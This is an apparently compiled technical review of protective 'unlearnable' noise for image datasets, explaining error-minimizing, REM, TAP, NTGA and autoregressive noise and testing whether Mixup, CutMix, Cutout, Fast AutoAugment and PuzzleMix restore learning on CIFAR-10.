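# Can data augmentation undo protective noise? Mixup, PuzzleMix and automatic augmentation against unlearnable data

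## What protective noise is and how it stops a model from learning

Protective noise is a small change that a data owner makes to an image before publishing it, so that a neural network trained on the image learns nothing useful from it. The image looks the same to a person. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "unlearnable examples" for images that carry such noise, along with one method for making them. Other methods followed within a year or two, as did attempts to undo the noise. Many of those attempts rely on data augmentation, the routine practice of cropping, flipping, recolouring or mixing training images.

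Owners want such noise because developers collect training images by scraping the web, often without asking. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a private company that gathered more than three billion face images without consent and used them to build a commercial recognition system. A social media company might also add noise to every photo on its site to keep competitors from training on its users' data.

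In the setting of Huang and colleagues, owners can alter their own images only once, before upload. They cannot see the rest of the training set or interfere with training. The model trainer has the published images. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) specifies that the trainer has neither the clean originals nor the noise on its own. The trainer can still choose any network and any preprocessing, even years after the images are uploaded.

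The noise also has to stay invisible, which limits its size. Most papers use a perturbation budget of 8/255: on the usual scale of 0 to 255, no colour value may move by more than 8. (Papers disagree about who the "attacker" is. Liu and colleagues use the word for the trainer, others for the owner.)

### Noise that makes images too easy

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. Ideally, the owner would pick the noise that gives the trained network the highest possible loss on clean test images. But evaluating each candidate noise requires a full training run. Finding the best noise exactly for a deep network would require computing gradients through that entire run, which is intractable, so practical methods all use substitutes for the exact solution.

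Huang and colleagues' substitute is error-minimizing noise, and it starts from an odd-sounding idea: make the images easier. A network learns from its mistakes, so an image that already produces almost no loss gives it almost no reason to change. They therefore look for noise δ that solves

min over θ of the average over i of [ min over δᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, θ the weights of a surrogate network f that the owner trains as a stand-in for the unknown target, L the loss and ε the budget. Both minimisations push the same quantity down, hence "min-min". (An ordinary adversarial example, the kind that fools a finished model, comes from maximising the loss over δ.) The algorithm alternates between the two:

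1. Train the surrogate for M steps on the images with their current noise. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, M is 10.
2. Freeze the surrogate and improve the noise. For each image, compute how the loss responds to each pixel, move every pixel a tenth of the budget in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip back anything that exceeds the budget. Repeat this 20 times when every image has its own noise.
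3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the noisy images. Stop if it is below a set threshold (1% when every image has its own noise), and otherwise return to step 1.

The training bursts in step 1 have to be short, presumably because a surrogate that trained for longer would reach a low loss from the content of the images, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce.

The 2021 results from Huang and colleagues remain the usual reference point. ResNet-18, a common image network, scores about 95% on clean test images after training on clean CIFAR-10. After training on fully protected CIFAR-10, it scored 19.93% when each image had its own perturbation and 16.42% when each class shared one. Guessing would give 10%. Huang and colleagues made the noise with a ResNet-18 surrogate, but it also lowered the accuracy of other networks. With separate perturbations for each image, DenseNet-121 fell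 to 20.25% and the older VGG-11 to 29.00%.

A trainer who tests a model on a held-out part of the same scraped dataset may not notice any of this, because the test images carry the noise too. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) trained a network on data with error-minimizing noise. It scored 99.99% on held-out images with the same kind of noise, but 10.02% on clean images.

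### The shortcut account

That 99.99% shows that the network learned something, which conflicts with the idea that protected images leave it nothing to learn. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) found the same with a different noise in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. Their ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of its protected training images, but 6.16% of the clean versions of those images.

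Most later work builds on the explanation from Yu and colleagues that the noise is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is missing from clean test images. Similarly, a network may identify cows by the grass behind them and fail when the grass is gone. Yu and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to the noise alone, giving each perturbation the label of its image. It reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimizing noise and on three of the four other noises they tried, and 91.5% on the fourth. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of model reached 49.9%.

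They then tested the converse, that an easy pattern is enough by itself to make noise work. They generated random patterns designed only so that a linear model could tell the classes apart, and ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 13.54%.

Liu and colleagues tested the link between noise and label more directly. They moved perturbations between images at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched the label that came with the noise. A network that used image content would do badly on this test, but networks trained on four types of noise scored between 89% and 99.5%. A network trained on robust error-minimizing noise scored only 17.71%, so the effect of that noise seems to depend on the image it is added to.

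Other evidence also suggests that "linearly separable" is too narrow a description. Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work showing that autoregressive noise, which protects very well, is not linearly separable. Effective noises may have in common only that a network learns them sooner than it learns the content. Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that protective noise pushes a deep network towards behaving like a linear one. They measured how much accuracy a network loses under a simple one-step adversarial attack, and the loss grew for all eight noises they tried. But a network could become easier to attack because it relies on brittle features, without becoming any more linear, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

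### One pattern per image or one per class

Sample-wise noise adds a different perturbation to each image, while class-wise noise adds the same perturbation to every image in a class, such as all images of cats.

The effect of random noise depends on whether it differs for each image or is the same throughout a class. When Fowl and colleagues added independent random noise to each CIFAR-10 image, ResNet-18 still reached 90.52% accuracy. Random noise that is identical within each class brings accuracy down to about chance, because each pattern then corresponds to a label. Huang and colleagues found that a network trained on class-wise random noise learns some image content first, so stopping around the fifteenth pass through the data recovers some of the accuracy. Their class-wise error-minimizing noise prevented this by keeping accuracy low throughout training.

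Class-wise noise takes less computation to make and is usually stronger, but it is also easier to find. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) note in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* that averaging the images of a class reveals the shared pattern, which the trainer can then subtract. A single leaked original would also reveal it. Sample-wise noise has no shared pattern that averaging could reveal, although the perturbations within a class still resemble one another enough for Yu and colleagues' linear model to sort them by class.

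Zhu and colleagues proved that a dataset with random class-wise noise becomes linearly separable with high probability if the images have enough pixels. For images as small as CIFAR-10's and a noise budget of 8/255, their lower bound on that probability is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Their experiment is more persuasive, because a linear classifier built directly from the noise patterns correctly classified 49,963 of 50,000 protected images.

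### Other recipes for the noise

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced robust error-minimizing noise (REM). REM adds a third layer to the objective, making it min-min-max, so the noise must keep the loss low even after the trainer has changed the image, within some radius, in the way that raises the loss most. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 takes more than 15 GPU-hours, according to Liu and colleagues.

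Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), from Fowl and colleagues, uses a surrogate model already trained on clean data and perturbs each image until the surrogate classifies it as a chosen wrong class. A dog image might acquire features that networks associate with cats while keeping the label "dog". A network trained on such images then classifies clean cat images as dogs, so its accuracy can fall below chance, to 7.25% on CIFAR-10. This shortcut is unusual because the misleading features also occur in clean test images, under another label.

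The neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA) returns to the owner's original problem. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) replaces the unknown network with a kernel, a measure of similarity between images that describes how very wide networks train. The kernel gives a closed-form formula for the trained model's predictions, so the noise can be adjusted without simulating a training run. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) found that several newer types of noise protect data better than NTGA.

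Autoregressive noise (AR) needs no surrogate. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues start from a few random pixels and compute each other pixel as a fixed weighted sum of its eight neighbours in a 3×3 window, with different weights for each class. The noise differs from image to image, but a small filter matched to a class's weights detects it in every image of that class. ResNet-18's accuracy falls to 11.75%.

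Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise also needs no surrogate model. They draw random points clustered around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner per class, and turn each coordinate into a square patch of uniform colour. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 takes under three seconds, compared with roughly an hour for error-minimizing noise on their hardware.

### When only part of the data carries noise

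All the accuracies so far come from training sets in which every image carries noise. A scraper's dataset will rarely look like that, and the headline effect vanishes quickly once clean images are present. Huang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise:

| Share of images protected | Accuracy, trained on everything | Accuracy, trained on the clean part only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
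| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

Their explanation is in the last column. Training on 10,000 clean images alone gives 84.30% accuracy, and adding 40,000 protected ones raises it by two and a half points. The noise still keeps the protected images from contributing much, but it cannot stop the network from learning from other people's clean images. Two 2026 papers, *When Priors Backfire* and *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization*, repeated the test with newer noises and found similar results.

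Liu and colleagues offer a mechanism that assumes the gradient from the protected images is perpendicular to the gradient from the clean ones. A training step with learning rate η, on data of which a fraction α is protected, then changes the loss on clean data by −η(1 − α) times the squared length of the clean gradient. Under this assumption, protected images slow learning a little but never reverse it. This mechanism cannot fully explain the effect of every noise. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained on the clean 5% of CIFAR-10 alone, they got 74.97% accuracy, and adding the other 95% with autoregressive noise lowered that to 62.69%, though with a spread of more than five points between runs.

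Protective noise works better for an individual owner than the table suggests, at least when they can cover a whole class. When Yu and colleagues put error-minimizing noise on one class of CIFAR-10, accuracy on that class fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 94.6%. In Huang and colleagues' face recognition experiment, 50 of the 10,575 people had protected photos, and the system recognised them 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. But the same network was still fairly accurate at determining whether two photos showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photos.

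### What augmentation has to achieve

Augmentation applies a random transformation to a training image each time the network sees it, chosen so that the label stays true: a mirrored cat is still a cat. Trainers do this anyway, because it improves accuracy on clean data. Huang and colleagues' 19.93% already includes random shifts, crops, flips and rotations, so the open question concerns stronger transformations. (They tried four in 2021, and the best result was 58.51%.)

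The trainer has x + δ and a label y, and both the content x and the noise δ predict y. A transformation T restores learning if the network can no longer predict y from what T leaves of the noise but can still predict it from what T leaves of the content. Turning every image the same solid grey removes both the noise and the content. Mirroring leaves both predictive, since it flips them together and the network can learn both versions.

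Small details of the noise can determine whether a transformation defeats it. In an early version of Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, each pixel had its own value, and ordinary cropping and flipping were enough to bring accuracy back up. Once they spread each value over an 8×8 patch, the noise survived the same augmentation. A plausible reason is that shifting an image by a pixel or two scrambles a pattern that changes at every pixel, but leaves most of each 8×8 patch where it was.

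Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues define the trainer's task as finding the transformations that give the lowest loss on clean test images. This assumes the trainer has clean images to test on. Without them, validation accuracy on scraped data can be nearly 100% whether or not the transformation has worked.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare between papers, because both the clean and the protected baselines vary. A more useful figure is the share of lost accuracy recovered:

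share recovered = (accuracy with augmentation − accuracy without it) ÷ (accuracy from clean data − accuracy without it)

In an invented example, a network scores 94% when trained on clean data, 20% when trained on protected data, and 57% when trained on protected data with augmentation. The noise lowered the score by 74 points and the augmentation restored 37 of them, so the share recovered is 50%. The share is negative if augmentation lowers the score further, and it can exceed 100% if the augmentation would also have helped on clean data.

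### Adversarial training as a yardstick

Many papers compare augmentation with adversarial training, a method originally meant to make models robust to attack. Before each update of the weights, the trainer searches for the change to each image, within a radius ρ, that raises the current loss the most, and then trains on the altered image:

min over θ of the average over i of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ρ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

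Adversarial training works well against error-minimizing noise. Fu and colleagues explain that the owner's noise gives a low loss at one point, the published image. The trainer's search moves away from that point to where the loss is high again, so the network has something to learn from. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 4/255, along with the share recovered, calculated from their accuracies. Clean data gave 94.66% accuracy under standard training and 89.51% under adversarial training.

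| Noise | Standard training | Adversarial training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 13.20% | 88.62% | 93% |
| TAP | 22.51% | 88.02% | 91% |
| NTGA | 16.27% | 88.96% | 93% |
| REM, built for radius 4/255 | 27.09% | 48.16% | 31% |

Adversarial training needs several extra gradient calculations for every update, and it lowers accuracy. The loss is mild on clean CIFAR-10, at about five points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 trained on clean images. A trainer working at that scale has good reason to try a transformation that needs less computation first.

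## Mixup, CutMix and PuzzleMix: what mixing images does to the noise

Mixup is a strong augmentation that takes little compute. It blends each training image with another picked at random, and blends their labels in the same proportion. If the blend is 70% cat image and 30% dog image, the network is trained to predict "70% cat, 30% dog". Trainers use Mixup because it improves accuracy on clean images. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes many methods derived from it, including CutMix and PuzzleMix.

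On protected data, Mixup blends the noise along with the content. It helps the trainer only if the noise becomes harder to learn from than the content does.

### The arithmetic of mixing

Mixup turns two images xᵢ and xⱼ, with labels yᵢ and yⱼ, into one new training example:

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The trainer draws the ratio λ, between 0 and 1, from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1 every ratio is equally likely, while a smaller α makes one image dominate most blends.

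If both images carry protective noise, the blend is

λ(xᵢ + δᵢ) + (1 − λ)(xⱼ + δⱼ) = [λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ] + [λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ]

The second bracket is the noise, which mixes in the same proportion as the labels. With class-wise noise, this leaves the shortcut intact. Suppose the noise adds 8 to one pixel in every cat image and subtracts 8 from the same pixel in every dog image. In a blend of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, the noise at that pixel is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2. The rule (noise + 8) ÷ 16 gives 1 for a pure cat and 0 for a pure dog. For the blend it gives (3.2 + 8) ÷ 16 = 0.7, which is the cat's share of the label. The rule also gives the cat's exact share at any other ratio.

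The same trick works with ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, far more than the ten noise patterns. Unless the patterns happen to be weighted sums of one another, there is a linear function g that returns 1 for the cat pattern and 0 for the other nine, and a similar function for every other class. A linear function of a blend is the blend of its values:

g(λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ) = λg(δᵢ) + (1 − λ)g(δⱼ)

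So a network that has learned g from unmixed images already gets every blended label right.

Recognising the content of an image, such as a cat, takes nonlinear features, and a network that can recognise a whole cat still has to learn to recognise a faint one with a dog blended over it. If this reasoning is right, Mixup makes the content harder to use and leaves class-wise noise as easy to use as before, which is the opposite of what the trainer wants.

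### Dilution, and why mixing works against backdoors

Earlier experiments had given trainers some reason for optimism about mixing. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested it against attacks that alter a small part of the training data. One attack, Witches' Brew, makes invisible changes to 1% of the training images so that the network misclassifies one chosen test image. It succeeded 90% of the time against ordinary training and 45% against Mixup. Blending four images at a time cut the success rate to 5%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 92.08% to 87.45%.

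An extended version of this work, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), states the hypothesis behind these tests, which is that mixing dilutes the modified images with others that are probably unmodified. When Witches' Brew poisons 1% of the images, 99 out of 100 randomly chosen partners are clean, but fully protected data has no clean images to mix in.

The overall share of clean data is only part of the story, though, as the same authors' backdoor experiments show. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to training images of one class, and the network later assigns any image with that trigger to that class. The trigger was a 4×4 patch of random pixels on CIFAR-10 images. Borgnia and colleagues put it on either a tenth of one class or all of it, and measured how often it fooled a ResNet-18:

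| Training | Attack success, 10% of the class patched | Attack success, 100% of the class patched |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 45.6% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 99.8% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 14.1% |

CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes and only one had patches, so at least 90% of the training set was clean in both columns. Yet Mixup halved the attack's success in one case and had no effect on it in the other.

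The mixing arithmetic explains this. When every image of a class has the trigger, a blend with 60% of such an image has the trigger at 60% strength and 60% of the label, so the trigger's strength predicts the label perfectly. If only a tenth of the class has the trigger, most images with that label lack it, and the network has to recognise the class some other way. Dilution therefore needs clean images with the same label. A fully protected dataset has none, and a scraped dataset has none for a person who has protected all of their own photos, however many clean photos of other people it contains.

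*DP-InstaHide* also contains a theoretical guarantee, which likewise depends on the poison being rare. Borgnia and colleagues proved that blending k images and then adding random noise gives at least k times stronger differential privacy than adding the noise alone. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the result. Leaving aside a small additive term, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Each further change multiplies that bound by e^ε again, so if an owner changes all 50,000 images, even an ε of 0.01 allows a factor of e^500, which is no practical limit.

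### Cutout and CutMix

CutMix did so well against the backdoor because it can remove a small patch entirely. It builds on Cutout, which blacks out a randomly placed square of the image and leaves the label alone. CutMix fills the hole with the same region of a second image:

x̂ = M ⊙ xᵢ + (1 − M) ⊙ xⱼ

Here M is a mask that is 0 inside a random rectangle and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. CutMix weights the two labels by the area each image fills. For an image of width W and height H, the rectangle measures W√(1 − λ) by H√(1 − λ), so it covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image unless it runs over the edge. With λ = 0.75 and a 32×32 image, the rectangle is 16×16, and the label is three quarters the first class and one quarter the second.

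The trigger in the backdoor experiments covered 16 of 1,024 pixels, so CutMix often pasted over it or copied a region that didn't include it. The network then trained on images of the triggered class without the trigger and had to learn what the class looked like. Its accuracy on clean images rose from 85.0% to 94.2%.

Most protective noise covers the whole image, so a cut cannot remove it. In a CutMix blend of two protected images, each pixel keeps the full-strength noise of the image it came from, and the two noises are never averaged together. A network that detects the noise locally and then averages over the image, as the last pooling layer of a ResNet-18 does, would predict the two labels in roughly the right proportions. Cutout with a 16×16 square leaves at least three quarters of the noise in place.

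If this account is right, CutMix and Cutout should work against noise that sits in one spot. One-pixel shortcut noise (OPS) is a suitable test because it changes only one pixel, in the same position in every image of a class. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with this noise and got 36.55% accuracy without strong augmentation, 67.94% with Cutout and 76.40% with CutMix. Cutout recovered 54% of the lost accuracy and CutMix 69%, even though every training image carried the noise. Mixup, which weakens the pixel but never removes it, recovered 15%. Against the other eleven noises in their comparison, CutMix never added more than six percentage points, and it lowered accuracy in five cases.

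### The first test, in 2021

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fully protected with error-minimizing noise, using four augmentation methods: Cutout with 16-pixel squares, Mixup, CutMix and Fast AutoAugment, which finds its policy by automatic search. They used a fixed Fast AutoAugment policy that changes contrast, brightness and sharpness, rotates the image and applies Cutout. Training on clean data gave 94.95% accuracy.

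| Augmentation | Sample-wise noise | Share recovered | Class-wise noise | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard crops and flips | 19.93% | – | 16.42% | – |
| Cutout | 19.30% | −1% | 14.62% | −2% |
| Mixup | 58.51% | 51% | 17.63% | 2% |
| CutMix | 22.40% | 3% | 16.19% | 0% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.70% | 30% | 22.89% | 8% |

The class-wise results fit the arithmetic well. Mixup, CutMix and Cutout each changed accuracy by no more than two points. But Mixup's 58.51% accuracy on sample-wise noise needs explaining. Huang and colleagues described their noise as fairly robust to all four methods, which is generous given that Mixup recovered half of the lost accuracy. Mixup's accuracy was still far below the roughly 85% they got from adversarial training.

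Yu and colleagues repeated the sample-wise test, training for longer and using settings from the papers that introduced each augmentation. On error-minimizing noise they got 18.9% with Cutout, 57.4% with Mixup, 32.3% with CutMix and 41.6% with Fast AutoAugment. All but CutMix are within about a point of the earlier figures. Huang and colleagues describe their CutMix as linear mixing on the cut region, so they may have blended the two images inside the rectangle instead of replacing one with the other, as the usual algorithm does.

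Huang and colleagues also varied the class-wise noise itself, in ways that might occur in practice. In one set of experiments they shrank it to a small patch and stuck it at a random place in each image. In another, each image received one of two noise patterns for its class, as if two groups of users had made their noise separately, or an owner had replaced a pattern that leaked. In a third they added random noise on top of the class pattern. They tried only Fast AutoAugment on these variants:

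| Class-wise noise | Standard training | Fast AutoAugment | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 patch | 87.23% | 90.66% | 44% |
| 16×16 patch | 19.19% | 36.69% | 23% |
| 24×24 patch | 26.42% | 50.60% | 35% |
| Whole image (32×32) | 16.42% | 22.89% | 8% |
| One of two patterns per class | 25.41% | 56.20% | 44% |
| One pattern plus random noise | 14.94% | 30.40% | 19% |

The 8×8 patch hardly protected the data to begin with. A 16×16 patch, covering a quarter of the image, protected it almost as well as noise over the whole image. A rectangle of noise is therefore enough for the network to learn from, which helps explain why CutMix does so little against the noise.

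Huang and colleagues suspect that the 16×16 patch held up better than the 24×24 one because a smaller patch more easily escapes the transformations. That cannot be the whole explanation, since noise over the whole image held up best. Unlike the patches, whole-image noise always occupies the same position, so the network is trained on an identical pattern each time and may be able to learn it despite more distortion.

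Adding a second noise pattern per class weakened the protection considerably, raising accuracy with Fast AutoAugment from 22.89% to 56.20%. Huang and colleagues note that adding more and more patterns would eventually turn class-wise noise into sample-wise noise, so this experiment is a first step from the class-wise column of the earlier table towards the sample-wise one. The second pattern should not help Mixup in the same way, though. Twenty patterns are still far fewer than 3,072 colour values, so a linear function could assign the right class to every pattern and the exact mixed label to every blend. Running Mixup on the two-pattern data would be an easy way to test this.

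### Why Mixup weakens sample-wise noise

Sample-wise noise gives each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images a different perturbation. A linear function has only 3,072 weights per class, which is generally too few to return exactly 1 for each of the 5,000 cat perturbations and exactly 0 for the 45,000 others. Without such a function, the noise in a blended image may not match the blended label.

Much sample-wise noise, including error-minimizing noise, is linearly separable, meaning that a linear model can sort it by class. A linear model's output on a blend of two images is the same blend of its outputs on each image, so one could object that Mixup should work no better against sample-wise noise than against class-wise noise.

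Sorting images into classes is easier than predicting the proportions of a blend. If the noise at one pixel lies between +2 and +8 for cats and between −8 and −2 for dogs, a threshold at zero sorts the unmixed images perfectly. But in a blend of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, the noise can have any value from −1 (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8) to 5 (0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2), and in a blend of 0.3 cat and 0.7 dog, any value from −5 to 1. If the pixel's noise is 0, the label could be 70% cat or 30% cat. The noise still carries information about the label, but a network that uses only the noise keeps making errors, and it can lower its loss further by learning from the images' content.

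On this account, noise should survive Mixup better when the perturbations within a class are more alike. Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise is a good test of this, because they drew each class's perturbations from around a single corner of a cube. With Mixup, accuracy reached 39.5% on that noise and 57.4% on error-minimizing noise. Relative to each noise's own baseline, Mixup recovered 32% of the accuracy lost to the synthetic noise and 50% of the accuracy lost to error-minimizing noise. Liu, Zhao and Larson found much smaller effects in the same order, 10% and 16%.

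Separability is a poor guide to what Mixup will do. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) fitted linear models to whole protected images, which are closer to what a network has to work with than the noise alone. A linear model fitted 53.94% of clean images in their test. The table compares their figures with the Mixup results of Liu, Zhao and Larson, who got 94.68% with clean data and no Mixup.

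| Noise | Linear fit to protected images | Accuracy without Mixup | Accuracy with Mixup | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 100% | 21.05% | 32.83% | 16% |
| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | 100% | 19.07% | 26.99% | 10% |
| REM | 77.21% | 25.44% | 34.48% | 13% |
| TAP | 62.40% | 8.17% | 19.14% | 13% |
| AR | 53.97% | 13.28% | 13.25% | 0% |
| NTGA | 31.48% | 42.46% | 43.03% | 1% |

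The share recovered mostly falls from the top of the table to the bottom, whereas it would rise if separability let noise survive mixing. The two noises that Mixup barely affected are the ones whose images a linear model fits no better than clean images.

Autoregressive noise (AR) is the most striking case. A linear model could sort only 39.58% of the perturbations themselves, against 53.88% of clean images, yet Mixup recovered nothing at all. A likely reason lies in the filter that detects each class's noise. The cat filter subtracts from each pixel the weighted sum of its neighbours, which gives zero everywhere on cat noise and something else on dog noise. Filtering is a linear operation, so on a blend it returns

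0 × λ + (1 − λ) × (its response to the dog noise)

The response shrinks in proportion as the cat's share grows. A linear classifier on raw pixels cannot use this, because the response is positive in some places and negative in others, and changes from image to image, but a small network that measures the size of the response can. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a two-layer convolutional network does separate autoregressive noise, and they suggest "simple" as a better description of effective noise than "linearly separable". For Mixup, noise seems to be simple in the relevant sense if it has a feature that scales with the blend.

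The papers disagree about error-minimizing noise, and none of this explains why. Mixup recovered about half of the lost accuracy for Huang and colleagues and for Yu and colleagues, but only 16% for Liu, Zhao and Larson. All three used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues and Liu, Zhao and Larson also trained for 60 epochs with the same initial learning rate, and their networks scored within about a point of each other without Mixup. The strength of the mixing, set by α, may have differed, but Huang and colleagues do not report theirs. Two runs of the same noise algorithm may also produce perturbations that cluster more tightly in one run than in the other.

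Mixup also loses its lead over CutMix on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training on clean data gave 62.04% accuracy. With error-minimizing noise and no strong augmentation, Liu, Zhao and Larson got 31.52%. CutMix raised that to 42.98%, but Mixup lowered it to 21.44%.

A trainer who suspects class-wise noise can do better than mixing by exploiting the same linearity that defeats Mixup. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the protected images, took its ten weight vectors, and removed each image's component in the space they span. If the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis for that space, each image x becomes x − QQᵀx. A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 89.98% on class-wise error-minimizing noise, up from 14.49%. The method was weaker on the sample-wise version, at 65.17%, and useless on autoregressive noise, at 13.03%. The method also needs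 the linear classifier. Subtracting each class's average image instead left accuracy at 13.05% on Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise. The average contains some of the class's real appearance, and the trainer does not know which average to subtract from a test image.

### PuzzleMix

Mixup and CutMix ignore what is in the images. CutMix may paste a patch of empty sky over a bird's head and still count most of the label as "bird". Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, set out to avoid this by choosing the regions that matter to the network and, if necessary, moving them so that both images' important parts fit into one picture. For each pair of images x₀ and x₁, the algorithm works as follows:

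1. Run both images through the current network and compute how strongly the loss responds to each pixel. Combine the three colour channels into one number per pixel (the square root of the sum of squares). This is the saliency map s(x).
2. Divide the image into a grid, picked at random from 2×2, 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16 for each batch. Average the saliency within each region and rescale the map to sum to 1.
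3. Draw a target ratio λ from a Beta distribution, as in Mixup.
4. Choose a mask z, which gives each region a value of 0 (show x₀), 1 (show x₁) or ½ (blend the two equally).
5. With the mask fixed, rearrange the regions of each image so that salient ones land where the mask shows them.
6. Combine the rearranged images according to the mask. The average of z is the second image's share of the label.

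In symbols, the new image is (1 − z) ⊙ Π₀ᵀx₀ + z ⊙ Π₁ᵀx₁, where Π₀ and Π₁ are matrices of zeros and ones that record where each region goes. The mask and the rearrangements come from minimising one objective:

− ‖(1 − z) ⊙ Π₀ᵀs(x₀)‖₁ − ‖z ⊙ Π₁ᵀs(x₁)‖₁ + β Σ ψ(zᵢ, zⱼ) + γ Σ φ(zᵢ, zⱼ) − η Σ log p(zᵢ) + ξ Σ ⟨Πₖ, C⟩

- The first two terms add up the saliency that remains visible from each image. The minus signs mean that more is better.
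- ψ is (zᵢ − zⱼ)² for neighbouring regions i and j. It penalises a mask that switches back and forth between the images.
- φ measures how much the pixel values jump at the border between neighbouring regions, so the cuts tend to fall where the two images match.
- p is a binomial probability with mean λ, which keeps the mask near the target ratio. For λ = ½ it gives the mask values 0, ½ and 1 probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼.
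- C holds the distance between every pair of grid positions. The last term charges for each move, so that regions travel only when the gain in visible saliency is worth it.

The weights β, γ, η and ξ set how much each term counts. A 2×2 grid shows how the main parts fit together. Suppose the saliency maps of images A and B are as follows, and set aside the smoothness and ratio terms:

| Region | Saliency in A | Saliency in B | Mask shows |
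|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Top right | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| Bottom left | 0.1 | 0.2 | B |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 0.2 | B |

The mask picks the more salient image in each region, so the mix shows 0.8 of A's saliency but only 0.4 of B's, whose most salient region is hidden behind A's. Swapping B's two left-hand regions brings that region down into view and raises B's visible share from 0.4 to 0.7. Two regions each move one step, so the swap is worthwhile if the gain of 0.3 exceeds 2ξ. The label is half A and half B, as with a CutMix rectangle that covers half the image, but the mix now shows most of the saliency of both images.

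To save time, Kim and colleagues do this only once per pair, solving first for the mask with nothing moved and then for the moves. The main extra computation is one additional forward and backward pass through the network for each batch, to compute the saliency. On clean CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, a wide residual network had an error of 15.95% with PuzzleMix, compared with 21.14% with standard training, 18.27% with Mixup and 17.50% with CutMix. Removing the half-and-half mask value raised the error to 17.39%, and removing the moves raised it to 16.38%, so the blending contributed more than the rearranging.

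### What saliency selects when the network has learned the noise

Kim and colleagues designed PuzzleMix for clean data, where the regions that affect the loss most tend to contain the object. On protected data the same calculation may select something else, and what it selects has to be inferred mostly from how the algorithm works.

Saliency is high where a small change to the pixels would change the loss most. If a network classifies images by their noise, the most salient pixels are where it relies on the noise most. The mask would then keep the most useful noise from both images, and the rearranging step would move noise that the mask would otherwise remove into the parts it keeps. In the 2×2 example, the combined picture would contain 80% of A's usable noise and 70% of B's, while a random cut of the same size would keep about half of each. By this reasoning, PuzzleMix would preserve the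 shortcut better than CutMix.

PuzzleMix's saliency depends on what the network has learned. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze networks trained on protected data and fitted only a new final layer, using 5,000 clean images. An untrained network scored 35.97%. The best score at any point in training was 39.56% with sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 34.09% with the class-wise version, so those networks had learned almost nothing about content that saliency could find. TAP gave 69.99%. With autoregressive noise the best score was 58.73%, but the useful features appeared in the first few epochs and then deteriorated. On some noises, PuzzleMix might therefore pick out real objects early in training and lose them later.

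The saliency map may also fail to single out any region. Most protective noise covers the whole image, and if the network relies on all of it about equally, the map will be nearly flat and small incidental differences will determine the mask. Rescaling makes this worse, because the algorithm still scales the map to sum to 1 when the network has fit the noise and the loss and its gradients are close to zero. PuzzleMix would then behave much like CutMix with irregular shapes, except that it would also blend some regions as Mixup does.

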